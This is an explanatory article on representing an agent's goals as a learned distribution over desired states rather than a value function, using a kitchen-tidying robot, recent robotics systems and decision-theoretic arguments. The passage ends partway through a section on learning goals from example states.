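# Giving an agent its goals as a learned model of desired states instead of a value function

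## What does it mean to give an agent a model of desired states instead of a value function?

An artificial agent needs some internal representation of what it should bring about. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by collecting numerical rewards, this is usually a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward the agent can expect from its present situation onward. A designer can instead give the agent a model of desired states, which is a learned probability distribution over the ways the world should be, given the circumstances. This model returns a situation rather than a number, for instance a picture of the finished job, and the agent then works to make the world match it.

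Robotics researchers have built both kinds of agent, and the choice between them is now a topic in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. People often confuse this choice with a separate one, which is whether the agent simulates possible futures before it acts.

### The terms, in one kitchen

Suppose the owner of a household robot asks it to tidy the kitchen. Two used mugs are by the sink, and an open cereal box is on the counter next to a coffee grinder, which the owner likes to keep out.

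A state is a description of the world at one moment. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on the key concepts of reinforcement learning, reserves the word for a complete description and calls an agent's partial view an observation. In robotics work, the word is often used more loosely, for a camera image or the list of numbers that a neural network computes from it. The context is everything that affects what the robot should bring about. Here, that means the current state, the instruction, and the owner's habit with the grinder. The policy is the rule or network that chooses the robot's actions.

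A reward is a number for a single state or step. The robot might earn one point per second for every object in its proper place. What it tries to maximise is the total over time, the return, which Stanford's *RL Basics* writes as

$$G_t=\sum_{k}\gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards a hundred steps away still matter; with $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent looks only about ten steps ahead. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$.

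A state's reward can differ sharply from its value. When the robot is halfway through sorting a cupboard and the contents are all over the counter, it earns little reward, but the state has high value because everything will be in place a minute later. If the counter is clear but the sink beside it is blocked with the tap running, the robot earns full reward in a state of low value, because the sink will soon overflow.

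A critic is any learned network that scores states, actions or plans, so a learned value function is one kind of critic. A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Applying it repeatedly to a sequence of actions produces a rollout, which is a simulated future.

### One decision, made two ways

A robot with a critic and a world model begins by proposing several sequences of actions. It might put the mugs in the dishwasher and the cereal on its shelf, push everything into the corner behind the toaster, or clear the whole counter, grinder included. The world model predicts where each sequence leads, and the robot scores the sequence by adding the rewards along the way to the value of the last state:

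$$J(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1})=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\, r(\hat s_k,a_k)+\gamma^T V(\hat s_T).$$

The hats mark predicted states, and the value term covers everything that happens after the simulation stops. If the three sequences score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, the robot carries out the first action of the sequence that scored 0.9, looks at the kitchen again, and repeats the procedure. Engineers call this loop model-predictive control.

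In *Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement*, Kee, Oh and colleagues (2025) built something close to this robot for tabletops. They trained a network to score a photograph of a table from 0 (messy) to 1 (tidy). To make the training data, they laid out tidy tables in simulation, scattered the objects one by one, and reversed the sequence, labeling the scenes with scores that rose in equal steps from the messiest to the tidy one. Before each action, the program searches a tree of possible pick-and-place moves. It predicts the result of a move by cutting the object out of the image and pasting it elsewhere, a hand-made substitute for a learned world model, and the network scores the resulting image. The system succeeded in 88.5% of simulated trials and in 17 of 20 on a real robot. Success meant a score above 0.85, so the same network was used to guide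 the search and to measure success, but Kee and colleagues had set the threshold from the judgments of 17 people. They also asked participants to finish tidying the tables to their own satisfaction. On dining tables, participants moved objects a total of 57 cm after the system had tidied, compared with 65 cm and 88 cm after two earlier methods.

A robot with a desired-state model starts with the outcome it should reach. The model, written $p^*(s \mid c)$, takes the context $c$ and generates a sample, which here is an image of the same kitchen with the mugs on the rack, the cereal on its shelf and the grinder where it was. A goal-conditioned policy, which takes a target state as an extra input, then produces movements that bring the kitchen closer to the image. The robot does not simulate pushing everything behind the toaster or compute a number for how bad that would be. The model has to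 be a distribution because many arrangements of the kitchen count as tidy. The mugs could also go in the dishwasher, for example, and each sample shows one arrangement.

*DALL-E-Bot* (Kapelyukh, Vosylius and Johns, 2022) does this with DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web. The robot photographs a table, names the objects on it, and turns the names into a prompt such as "A fork, a knife, a plate, and a spoon, top-down". A mask marks the parts of the picture that the generator must not change, including any object the robot may not move. In the kitchen, such a mask would keep the grinder in place. The program generates a batch of images, discards those with overlapping objects or the wrong number of them, and keeps the image whose contents best match the real table. It then calculates how far to shift and turn each object, and the arm moves them.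 The score used to select the image measures whether it shows the same objects as the real table, not how tidy they are. A newer system, *GIFT* (2026), prompts an image editor for a picture with the robot's current view on the left and the same scene after the task on the right.

### LeCun's architecture, the standard case of critic plus rollouts

The most common example of an agent with a critic and a world model is the design in LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its six modules. A perception module estimates the current state. The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts the states that would follow a proposed sequence of actions. A cost module reduces a state to one number, the agent's "discomfort", so lower is better. An actor proposes action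 sequences, a short-term memory tracks states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

The cost module has two parts, an intrinsic cost and a critic. Designers fix the intrinsic cost, and training does not change it. It measures immediate trouble, such as damage to the robot or a breach of a built-in constraint. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so it is a value function with the sign reversed. In the kitchen, the intrinsic cost would rise when the arm hit the cupboard door, and the critic would learn to assign a high cost to states in which the door stands open in the arm's path.

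The actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost and outputs only its first action. Because the modules are differentiable, the agent can compute how a small change to each action would change the cost, and so improve the whole sequence step by step without relying on trial and error. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) likens this cycle to model-predictive control with a learned world model, and contrasts it with reinforcement learning because the agent can work out the cost of an action without taking it.

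Even this architecture uses desired states. In its hierarchical version, an upper level plans in abstract steps, and each step becomes a condition that the states at the level below must satisfy, such as having the ingredients properly mixed. Meta AI calls these conditions subgoals. The upper level chooses them by minimising cost, so the choice ultimately depends on the critic. LeCun left open how to train the critic, among other details.

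### Where the alternative comes from

Classical AI planning specifies a task by an initial state, the available actions and a goal condition, and the planner searches for actions that lead from the initial state to one that meets the goal condition. Active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, gives the agent a prior preference, which is a probability distribution over the outcomes it is built to bring about. Richard Ngo's alignment essay *On Goal-Models* draws on related ideas and defines a goal-model as a model of how the agent wants the world to be, the counterpart of a world model.

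Roboticists adopted desired states for practical reasons. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) explains in its survey of earlier work that a goal-conditioned controller takes the desired outcome as an input, so its builders don't need to train a separate policy for every objective. Someone still has to supply the outcome, and if the goal is a photograph of a tidy kitchen, someone has to tidy the kitchen before taking it. Image generators removed the need to stage the goal this way. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced SuSIE, a system in which an image editor turns the current view into a picture of the next subgoal and a goal-conditioned policy reaches it.

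### Two separate choices

In the kitchen example, the critic was used with rollouts and the desired-state model without them, but neither pairing is necessary. *TarGF* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) shows this by using a single learned distribution in two ways. It trains a network $\Phi$ on examples of well-arranged layouts to estimate $\nabla_s \log p_{tar}(s)$, the direction in which a small change to the layout $s$ raises its probability fastest under the distribution $p_{tar}$ that the examples came from. One version of the agent has no critic and compares no futures. It moves each object along its component of that direction, while a collision-avoidance program corrects the velocities.

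That collision-avoidance program assumes round objects, which rules out most furniture. For rooms, Wu and colleagues therefore turned the same network into a reward,

$$r_t=\langle \Phi(s_t),\, s_t-s_{t-1}\rangle,$$

which is positive when the last movement went the way the network points. They added a penalty for collisions and trained the agent with soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm. Model-free agents have no world model. The critic learns from experience how much future reward an action tends to bring, the policy learns to prefer actions that the critic rates highly, and when the time comes to act the policy produces an action directly. This is a critic without rollouts, and it took its reward from a distribution over desired states.

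The reverse combination, a desired state with rollouts, is common among planners that work from goal images. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a video network on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a world model called V-JEPA 2-AC on top of it with under 62 hours of robot recordings that carried no labels for reward, task or success. A person gives the robot an image of the goal. The network encodes that image as $z_g$, and the robot searches for the actions that minimise

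$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T})=\lVert P(a_{1:T};\,s_k,z_k)-z_g\rVert_1,$$

the distance between $z_g$ and the encoding that the world model $P$ predicts after $T$ actions, starting from the arm's position $s_k$ and the encoded view $z_k$. The search draws random action sequences, keeps those that end nearest the goal, draws new ones around them, and repeats. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the robot received three goal images in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final scene. The planner has no reward and no learned value function. It also lacks a distribution, since the user supplies a single target. *RoboJEPA* (2026) follows the same approach with a much larger collection of robot demonstrations, and *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) uses the same kind of search.

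For a desired state without rollouts, a recent example is π0.7, a robot control model from the company Physical Intelligence. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, pair the policy with an image generator that samples a subgoal

$$g^*\sim p_\psi(g^*\mid o_t,\hat\ell,m),$$

where $o_t$ is the current camera view, $\hat\ell$ a short instruction such as "open the fridge door", and $m$ a set of labels for the speed and quality wanted. This has the form of $p^*(s \mid c)$ exactly. The policy takes the image as an input and outputs a block of 50 movement steps, of which the robot executes 15 or 25 before the policy runs again. A new image arrives when the instruction changes, or after four seconds. Ai and colleagues call the generator a "world model", a confusing name given that it receives no actions and depicts what should happen next. Its pictures also reach only to the end of the current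 subtask, and either a person or a separate language-based policy decides what that subtask is. The images are optional, and the policy can run on the instruction alone.

| | Agent unrolls futures | Agent does not unroll futures |
|---|---|---|
| Goal held as a learned score | LeCun's 2022 architecture; the tabletop search of Kee and colleagues | Soft actor-critic, as Wu and colleagues used it for rooms |
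| Goal held as a desired state or a distribution over such states | V-JEPA 2-AC | π0.7 with subgoal images; DALL-E-Bot |

### Loose uses of "value function"

In the strict sense, a value function estimates future reward from a state, or from a state and an action. Writers also use the term for the score of a whole plan, or for a rating of a state as it stands. Kee and colleagues, for example, write $V$ for their tidiness score, although their network rates the table in the picture and does not estimate later rewards. The distinction matters most in arguments about planning. If a rollout runs to the end of the task and the agent knows the reward for every step, the agent can add up the rewards and needs no value function in the strict sense. The shorter the rollout, the more of the future the value function has to cover, and an agent with no rollouts depends on it for everything beyond the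 next action.

Goal-image planners blur the distinction between a model of desired states and a value function, because the distance to a goal image is itself a number that ranks states. An encoding can place two scenes close together even when many actions separate them, as with a mug beside a closed cupboard and the same mug inside it. *VJEPA* (2026) describes later work that trains the encoding so that distances approximate a goal-conditioned value function, which measures a state's value relative to a particular goal. A planner using this encoding receives its goal as an image but ranks simulated futures by an approximate value function.

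## Is a distribution over desired states just a utility function in another form?

A desired-state model gives more desired states higher probabilities, so an agent can use it to score states. Decision theorists call a numerical score for outcomes a utility function. An agent maximises expected utility when it takes the action whose outcomes score highest on average. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, a distribution can be converted into a utility function and vice versa. Whether the agent behaves like a utility maximiser depends on how it uses the distribution. It can aim for outcomes with a high average log-probability, or it can try to reproduce the whole distribution, and these aims lead to different choices.

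### The conversion

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, derived the conversion from the theory of codes. An efficient code gives short strings to frequent symbols, as Morse code does with its single dot for "e" and four signs for "q". If outcomes follow the distribution $p^*$, the best code spends $-\log_2 p^*(s)$ bits on outcome $s$, so an outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit and an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three. Now suppose that the code stays the same while the agent's action changes how often each outcome occurs, to a distribution $q$. The average length of a description becomes

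$$L(q)=-\sum_s q(s)\,\log p^*(s),$$

which information theorists call the cross-entropy. If we set $u(s)=\log p^*(s)$ plus any constant, expected utility equals $-L(q)$ plus that constant. The action with the highest expected utility is therefore the one that makes the outcome cheapest to describe in the code built for $p^*$. Wentworth's example is building a house. In a code designed for a world that probably contains a house, a pile of lumber needs a long description, and turning the lumber into a house shortens it.

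The opposite direction starts from any utility function $u$. Multiplying $u$ by a positive number $\alpha$ and adding a constant $\beta$ changes none of the agent's choices, so there is room to pick both numbers. Setting $\alpha u(s)+\beta=\ln p^*(s)$ and taking exponentials gives $p^*(s)=e^{\beta}e^{\alpha u(s)}$. These values are always positive, and the right $\beta$ makes them sum to one:

$$p^*(s)=\frac{e^{\alpha u(s)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{\alpha u(s')}}.$$

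Three outcomes with utilities 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when $\alpha=1$, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 when $\alpha=2$. Both distributions encode the same preferences, so each utility function corresponds to a family of distributions.

*A conversion between utility and information*, an earlier paper by Ortega and Braun, derives the same formula by starting from probabilities and placing three requirements on rewards. Rewards must be real numbers. They must add up, so that the reward of having coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given the coffee. And a more probable event must have a higher reward. Since the probability of having coffee ($x$) and a croissant ($y$) is the product $\Pr(x)\Pr(y\mid x)$, but the rewards must form a sum, the only rewards that meet all three requirements are $r(x)=k\log\Pr(x)$ for some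 positive $k$.

The argument depends mostly on the third demand. Ortega and Braun justify it by treating a system's likely histories as the ones the system tends to bring about, so a single distribution describes both what the agent expects and what it wants. Wentworth uses one model for what will happen and another for what the agent is steering towards. A robot may predict a messy kitchen but want a tidy one, so a desired-state model needs this separation.

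When the conversion starts from a distribution over single states, it produces a counterpart of the reward, not the value function, because $\log p^*(s)$ gives the half-sorted cupboard a low score no matter how soon the robot will finish sorting it.

### What the conversion takes for granted

Suppose that a model of the tidy kitchen gives three places for the clean mugs: the drying rack (A) with probability 0.7, the dishwasher (B) with 0.2, and the windowsill (C) with 0.1. The natural logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. An agent that maximises expected log-probability is then indifferent between the dishwasher for certain and a gamble with a 36% chance of the rack and otherwise the windowsill, because

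$$0.36\times(-0.36)+0.64\times(-2.30)\approx-1.61.$$

Nobody asked the owner about such a gamble. If the 0.7 came from counting where mugs stood in photographs of the owner's kitchen, using its logarithm as a utility treats a frequency as a strength of preference. The owner may have no preference among the three places and use the rack mostly because it is closest to the sink, or may much prefer the dishwasher, which is usually full. The logarithm gives the same utilities in both cases because the counts are the same.

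The numbers also depend on how finely the model divides up the world. If it distinguishes the dishwasher's upper and lower baskets and gives each 0.1, each version of B now scores the same as the windowsill. In Ortega and Braun's system, the reward for "the dishwasher, in either basket" is the logarithm of the summed probability, which is higher than the reward for either basket. Under ordinary expected utility, if both baskets are equally good, "the dishwasher, in either basket" has the same expected utility as each basket.

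A third gap is that the conversion yields a separate utility function for each context $c$, because the probabilities $p^*(s\mid c)$ sum to one within each context. A model can describe the best available outcome when the kitchen is on fire and when it is untidy, but the two sets of log-probabilities don't imply that the fire is worse. This matters only if the agent can influence its context.

### Infinite outcomes and the charge of triviality

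In the comments on Wentworth's post, Daniel Kokotajlo raised a problem with unlimited goals. A description cannot be shorter than zero bits, so some state must have the shortest description and count as the best. But an agent that always wants more paperclips has no best state. Rohin Shah replied that more utility takes a bigger world. If the world has room for only ten paperclips, describing it might take 100 bits before optimisation and one bit after. With room for $10^{100}$ paperclips, it might take $10^{101}$ bits before and still one bit after, so optimisation saves more bits in a bigger world.

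Wentworth traced the mathematical difficulty to the sum used to make the probabilities add up to one. This sum is infinite if utility is one per paperclip with no upper limit, and even if every number of paperclips has the same utility. He therefore capped the number of paperclips at $n$, calculated the length of each description, and then raised the cap. The length for $X$ paperclips is $\ln Z_n-\alpha X$, where $Z_n$ is the sum up to the cap. The first term grows without limit as the cap rises, but it is the same for every $X$, so the differences between lengths stay finite and still rank the outcomes correctly. Statisticians call the result an improper distribution. The equal-utility case also shows that Ortega and Braun's theorem, which covers countably infinite sets of outcomes as long as desirability has an upper bound, needs the further condition that this sum is finite.

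The reply preserves the equivalence for an agent that only compares scores, but not for one that generates a target and then works towards it, because an improper distribution can't be sampled. With the cap in place, a sample would almost always lie close to the cap, so the target grows without limit as the cap rises. A generator of desired states can therefore only represent goals for which the sum converges.

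A commenter called localdeity argued that equating utility with description length is right only in a degenerate sense. Imagine a world with $2^{100}$ possible states, of which a person hates a random quarter and likes the rest equally. Getting what this person wants shortens the description from 100 bits to 99.58, a tiny change however intense the hatred. Wentworth thought this was a desirable result, since someone who likes three quarters of all states is easy to satisfy. localdeity then gave the example of a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes and ten heavy rocks. Filling the top row narrows down the possible states as much as filling the bottom row, but takes far more work. Wentworth answered that the energy used to lift the rocks could have served goals elsewhere, so a full account would include that loss. localdeity pointed out that used energy usually becomes waste heat, which has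 many possible states, so the count of states still would not reflect the energy used.

That objection works against using description length to measure effort or how much is at stake, but not against the conversion between utility functions and distributions. Still, we can infer little about behaviour from the conversion. If every utility function on a finite set has a matching distribution, then learning that an agent's goal is a distribution doesn't rule out anything the agent might want.

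Which form the agent stores may still matter a great deal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) borrows the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. Two goals, like two sentences, can differ in form but share a meaning. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" lead to much the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan from, because thinking of one dish is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. A distribution that produces an example of the finished kitchen has a similar advantage over a score that can only rate kitchens someone else proposes.

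### Aiming for likely outcomes or matching the distribution

So far the agent has used $p^*$ to score outcomes. It could instead choose the action whose distribution of outcomes $q$ comes closest to $p^*$. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p^*)=\sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p^*(s)}=\underbrace{-\sum_s q(s)\ln p^*(s)}_{\text{cross-entropy}}-\underbrace{H(q)}_{\text{entropy}},$$

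where the entropy $H(q)=-\sum_s q(s)\ln q(s)$ measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero for a certain outcome. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the agent in the mug example can choose between two actions. The first always puts the mugs on the rack, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.36 nats, an entropy of zero and a divergence of 0.36. The second puts them on the rack, in the dishwasher or on the windowsill with the desired probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its cross-entropy and entropy are both 0.80 and its divergence is zero. An agent that maximises expected log-probability chooses the first action because its cross-entropy is lower, while an agent that matches the distribution chooses the second because its divergence is lower.

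Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call the two aims evidence objectives and divergence objectives. They illustrate the difference with a desired distribution made of two bell curves, centred on 1 and 4. When they adjusted a predicted distribution to maximise expected log-probability under the desired one, it shrank to a very narrow spike at the highest peak. When they minimised the divergence between the two distributions instead, the predicted distribution matched both curves almost exactly.

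An agent can match a distribution without computing a divergence. If it draws a target from $p^*$ each time and always reaches it, its outcomes over many occasions follow $p^*$. The robot control model π0.7 comes close to this procedure, to the extent that it reaches what its sampled subgoal images show. If a tenth of the training examples were mistakes, an agent that samples its targets this way would reproduce the mistakes a tenth of the time. An agent that maximises expected log-probability would avoid them whenever it could, but it would also avoid every legitimate arrangement except the most common one.

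For a matching agent, $\alpha$ is also no longer arbitrary. Squaring the three probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. An agent that maximises expected log-probability makes the same decisions with these new numbers, but a matching agent would start using the rack 91% of the time.

Millidge and colleagues suggest that matching could explain a well-known oddity in human choices. When one option pays off 90% of the time and the other 10%, people often choose the worse option about a tenth of the time. They then win 82% of trials, when always choosing the better option would win 90%. Matching gives this result if the desired distribution assigns 0.9 and 0.1 to the two options. But if the distribution is over winning and losing, with nearly all of its probability on winning, a matching agent chooses the better option every time. The explanation therefore depends on whether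 people's desired distribution is over options or outcomes.

### When the two aims coincide

The two aims differ only through the entropy term, so they agree whenever the agent's choice leaves entropy unchanged. If the outcome of every available action is certain, both agents pick the rack. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about environments where the randomness of the agent's sensory inputs is constant. Matching then reduces to seeking the inputs that the target distribution makes most likely. The two aims also agree in the limit where $p^*$ puts all its probability on one outcome.

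Wentworth went further and argued that one can always make the entropy constant by describing more of the world. Suppose a loaded die always rolls, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent chooses only whether to follow it or always use the rack. If the description includes both the die's result and the mugs' position, its entropy is 0.80 either way. Suppose also that the enlarged target treats all three die results as equally desirable. Following the die then gives a divergence of 1.10 and ignoring it gives 0.65, so the matching agent uses the rack every time. The trick is valid, which means "match the desired distribution" is an incomplete instruction until someone specifies which parts of the world the distribution covers.

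Without that trick, matching is not equivalent to maximising the expected value of any utility function over the three positions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function exactly when they satisfy four conditions. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) states them for agents that act over time. The preferences must rank every pair of gambles, and the ranking must be transitive. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change their order. And if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be as good as B.

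Matching violates the mixing condition. An agent that matches $p^*$ prefers the rack for certain, with a divergence of 0.36, to a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the dishwasher and a one-third chance of the windowsill, with a divergence of 1.20. If each option is mixed with a 70% chance of the rack, leaving a 30% chance of the original option, the first is still the rack for certain, but the second becomes $p^*$ itself, with a divergence of zero, so the agent now prefers the second.

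This causes a problem for an agent that reconsiders its plan as it goes. Suppose the robot rolls a die to produce the 70/20/10 spread, and the roll selects the dishwasher. If the robot then considers only what can still happen, following the roll has a divergence of 1.61 and rolling again has a divergence of zero, so it rolls again. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some policy stays optimal at every step if the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies a weaker form of the mixing condition. Matching fails the weaker form too, so their guarantee does not apply.

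Breaking the condition is sometimes reasonable, though. A parent with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child. No utility function over who gets the treat can make the coin toss better than both of its results, but a target of 50/50 makes it the best choice. The parent shouldn't toss again after seeing the result, and to rule that out, the goal has to cover the toss as well as who gets the treat.

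### Expected free energy and the value of finding out

An agent often doesn't know some relevant fact, such as which cupboard the mugs belong in. Let $x$ stand for the hidden fact and $o$ for what the agent will observe. The entropy of the observations then splits into two parts,

$$H(o)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\,H(o\mid x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{I(o;x)}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

The noise is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew $x$. The information gain is how much the agent expects its observations to reduce its uncertainty about $x$. Because matching the desired distribution rewards entropy, Millidge and colleagues conclude that it makes an agent seek information, and that maximising expected log-probability does not.

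This conclusion needs qualifying because the divergence depends only on how often each observation occurs, not on why. For example, suppose two buttons each light a red lamp half the time and a green lamp the other half. One button picks the color at random, while the other's color shows which cupboard the mugs belong in. Both buttons produce the same distribution of observations and therefore the same divergence, so a matching agent doesn't prefer the informative one.

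Active inference, the theory in which an agent's goal is a prior preference over outcomes, uses a quantity that does separate them. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the theory, calls it expected free energy. When the agent's inferences are exact, it takes the form

$$G=-\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p^*(o)]-I(o;x)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(o)\,\|\,p^*(o))+\mathbb{E}_x\,H(o\mid x),$$

and the agent chooses the action with the lowest $G$. In the first form, it is the cross-entropy minus the information gain. In the second, it is the matching objective plus a penalty for noise, which cancels the part of the entropy bonus that noise would otherwise earn. Applied to the mug distribution, the three objectives give the following scores in nats, where lower is better.

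| What the action leads to | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| A, B and C in the proportions 70/20/10, by pure chance | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The same proportions, where the outcome fully reveals a hidden fact | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The information gain shrinks as the agent learns about its surroundings. Millidge and colleagues therefore expect that minimising expected free energy will gradually turn into maximising expected log-probability, at least in a world that is ultimately deterministic. A commenter on Wentworth's post, mattmacdermott, noted that the remaining term is exactly the description length that Wentworth had derived. Friston also often builds the prior preference by applying the exponential formula to a utility function, and in those cases the distribution is just a different notation for that function.

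Hafner and colleagues try to derive curiosity from matching a target distribution alone. The target covers the agent's sensory inputs and its internal variables, such as its beliefs about hidden facts. If the target captures how beliefs and inputs depend on each other, reducing the joint divergence pushes the agent towards inputs that are informative about those facts. They offer this as a way of classifying existing methods and ran no experiments. By contrast, the soft actor-critic algorithm rewards randomness in the agent's actions. According to Millidge and colleagues, this encourages only random exploration, which is too slow when there are many possible actions and rewards are rare.

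### Goals that no reward can express

If expected log-probability is equivalent to utility, a desired-state model might share the limits of reward. Reward in reinforcement learning is usually Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. David Abel and others showed in 2021 that some goals have no Markov reward. Abel and Ho explain the result by dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses this division if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable one, and some divisions can't be expressed by any Markov reward.

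For example, suppose the robot hangs up a dishcloth every morning and evening, on either of two hooks. The owner doesn't mind which hook, as long as it is the same one both times. The state records the time of day but not which hook the robot used last, and the return is the reward for the morning choice plus the reward for the evening choice. No reward can rank both matching pairs above the mismatched ones, because "left, left" beats "left, right" only if the left hook has the higher reward in the evening, while "right, right" beats "right, left" only if the right hook does.

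A distribution over single states has the same limitation, because it also scores the evening's result without regard to the morning. A distribution over whole days can express the goal by assigning probability 0.5 to "left, left", 0.5 to "right, right", and 0 to the other two combinations. A reward for whole days could also express it, as could a reward over states that include a memory of the morning. The extra expressive power therefore comes from what the goal describes, not from storing it as a distribution. The same applies to the temporal logics that Abel and Ho list among richer goal languages, which let a designer require that one thing happen before another.

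In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues proved a theorem about which preferences a Markov reward can represent. In Abel and Ho's restatement, the preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. The fifth requires, roughly, that adding the same experience before two possible futures shrinks the difference between them by a discount factor. The theorem also rests on assumptions about how preferences between policies relate to preferences between outcomes, and other researchers may choose different assumptions.

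Goals outside these limits can still be workable. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe an agent that ranks any plan with even a slight chance of certain events below every plan with none, because it considers the risk unacceptable. Another of their agents uses a second criterion only to break ties on the first. No reward expresses either agent's preferences exactly, but optimal policies exist for both.

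A desired-state distribution can capture part of the first case. If it gives the forbidden event a probability of exactly zero, the logarithm is minus infinity, and so is the expected score of every plan that might cause the event. All risky plans then tie, so an agent with no safe option has no basis for choosing a small risk over a large one. Neural networks also seldom output a probability of exactly zero, and with a small positive probability the penalty is finite, so the ban is no longer absolute.

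### What a single state leaves out

A description of a tidy kitchen doesn't include how it got that way. One robot might wash both mugs, while another breaks one and replaces it with an identical mug from the cupboard. If the camera images afterwards are identical, a distribution over images gives both results the same probability. The model also doesn't specify a deadline for tidying the kitchen or how long it should stay tidy.

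In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) define goals over whole courses of events to avoid this limitation. Their example is a walk to the park with six possible routes. If only reaching the park matters, the six are equivalent. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, the routes fall into two groups, those that pass the café and those that don't, even though all six end in the same place.

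Formally, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions, and a policy produces a probability distribution over experiences. A goal $g$ is a ranking of such distributions. Distributions that the goal ranks equally form a class, which Amir and colleagues call a telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. An ordinary desired-state model names one distribution that the agent should bring about. A telic state can contain many, and the agent is free to choose whichever is easiest to reach. To measure how far a policy $\pi$ is from a telic state $S$, they use

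$$\min_{P\in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\pi),$$

where $P_\pi$ is the distribution that the policy produces. A standard theorem about rare events, Sanov's theorem, gives this quantity a concrete meaning. The chance that a long run of experiences happens to look like a member of $S$ falls exponentially with the length of the run, and the divergence is the rate at which it falls. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to reduce it.

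The desired distribution comes first in this divergence but second in the matching objective. If a policy uses the rack every time and the target is 70/20/10, the divergence is 0.36 in the earlier order and infinite in this one, because the policy never produces two outcomes that the target includes. In this order, an agent must produce every outcome in the distribution it is trying to match. Taking the minimum over the class weakens this requirement, since the agent only has to match the nearest member.

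Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) note in *States as goal-directed concepts*, an earlier version of the theory, that ordinary reward is a special case of this scheme. They also tested whether they could infer such goals from behaviour. Rats smelled an odour that indicated which of two wells would deliver sugar water, and one well gave either a larger amount or a shorter wait. The researchers assumed that each rat's goal was a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small amounts, short minus long waits, and right minus left choices. The weights that best fitted the rats' behaviour for amount and waiting time, but not for side, were significantly larger than those fitted to simulated random choices. The result is sensible, but ordinary reward can also express a goal made of weighted counts, so the experiment does not test whether the theory can capture goals that ordinary reward cannot.

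Suppose that an animal gets food only after visiting several places in order, with a time limit between visits. A Markov reward could represent this task only if the state recorded every place visited and the time since the last visit, and the number of such states grows exponentially with the number of places. Amir and colleagues (2025) predict that an agent which groups whole sequences by whether they meet the requirement would learn faster, provided that it already has a detailed representation of its goal. If that representation is a learned distribution over desired sequences, the designer would need examples of how people get the kitchen tidy, not just photographs of the finished room.

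## What data can a model of desired states be learned from, and what does it then represent?

Researchers have learned goals from examples of end states, demonstrations and comparisons, but the resulting probabilities mean different things. If the data are photographs of tidy kitchens, a state's probability can reflect how often people supplied that state as an example. If the data are videos of people tidying, it can reflect how often the state occurs on the way to success. If people looked at pairs of pictures and picked one from each, it can reflect how reliably they choose that state over the alternatives.

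### Examples of finished states

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older way of learning a goal from data, infers a reward from complete expert demonstrations. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) extended it to cases where the designer has only samples of the goal states. In this method, called VICE, the agent maximises the probability that an event, such as the kitchen being tidy, happens at some point in the future. The paper tests VICE on continuous control tasks, including some where the agent sees only images and a reward would be hard to write by hand.

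Designers often turn a collection of examples into a score by training a classifier to tell the examples from the states that the agent itself visits. If it sees equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier assigns state $s$ the probability

$$D(s)=\frac{p^*(s)}{p^*(s)+q(s)}$$

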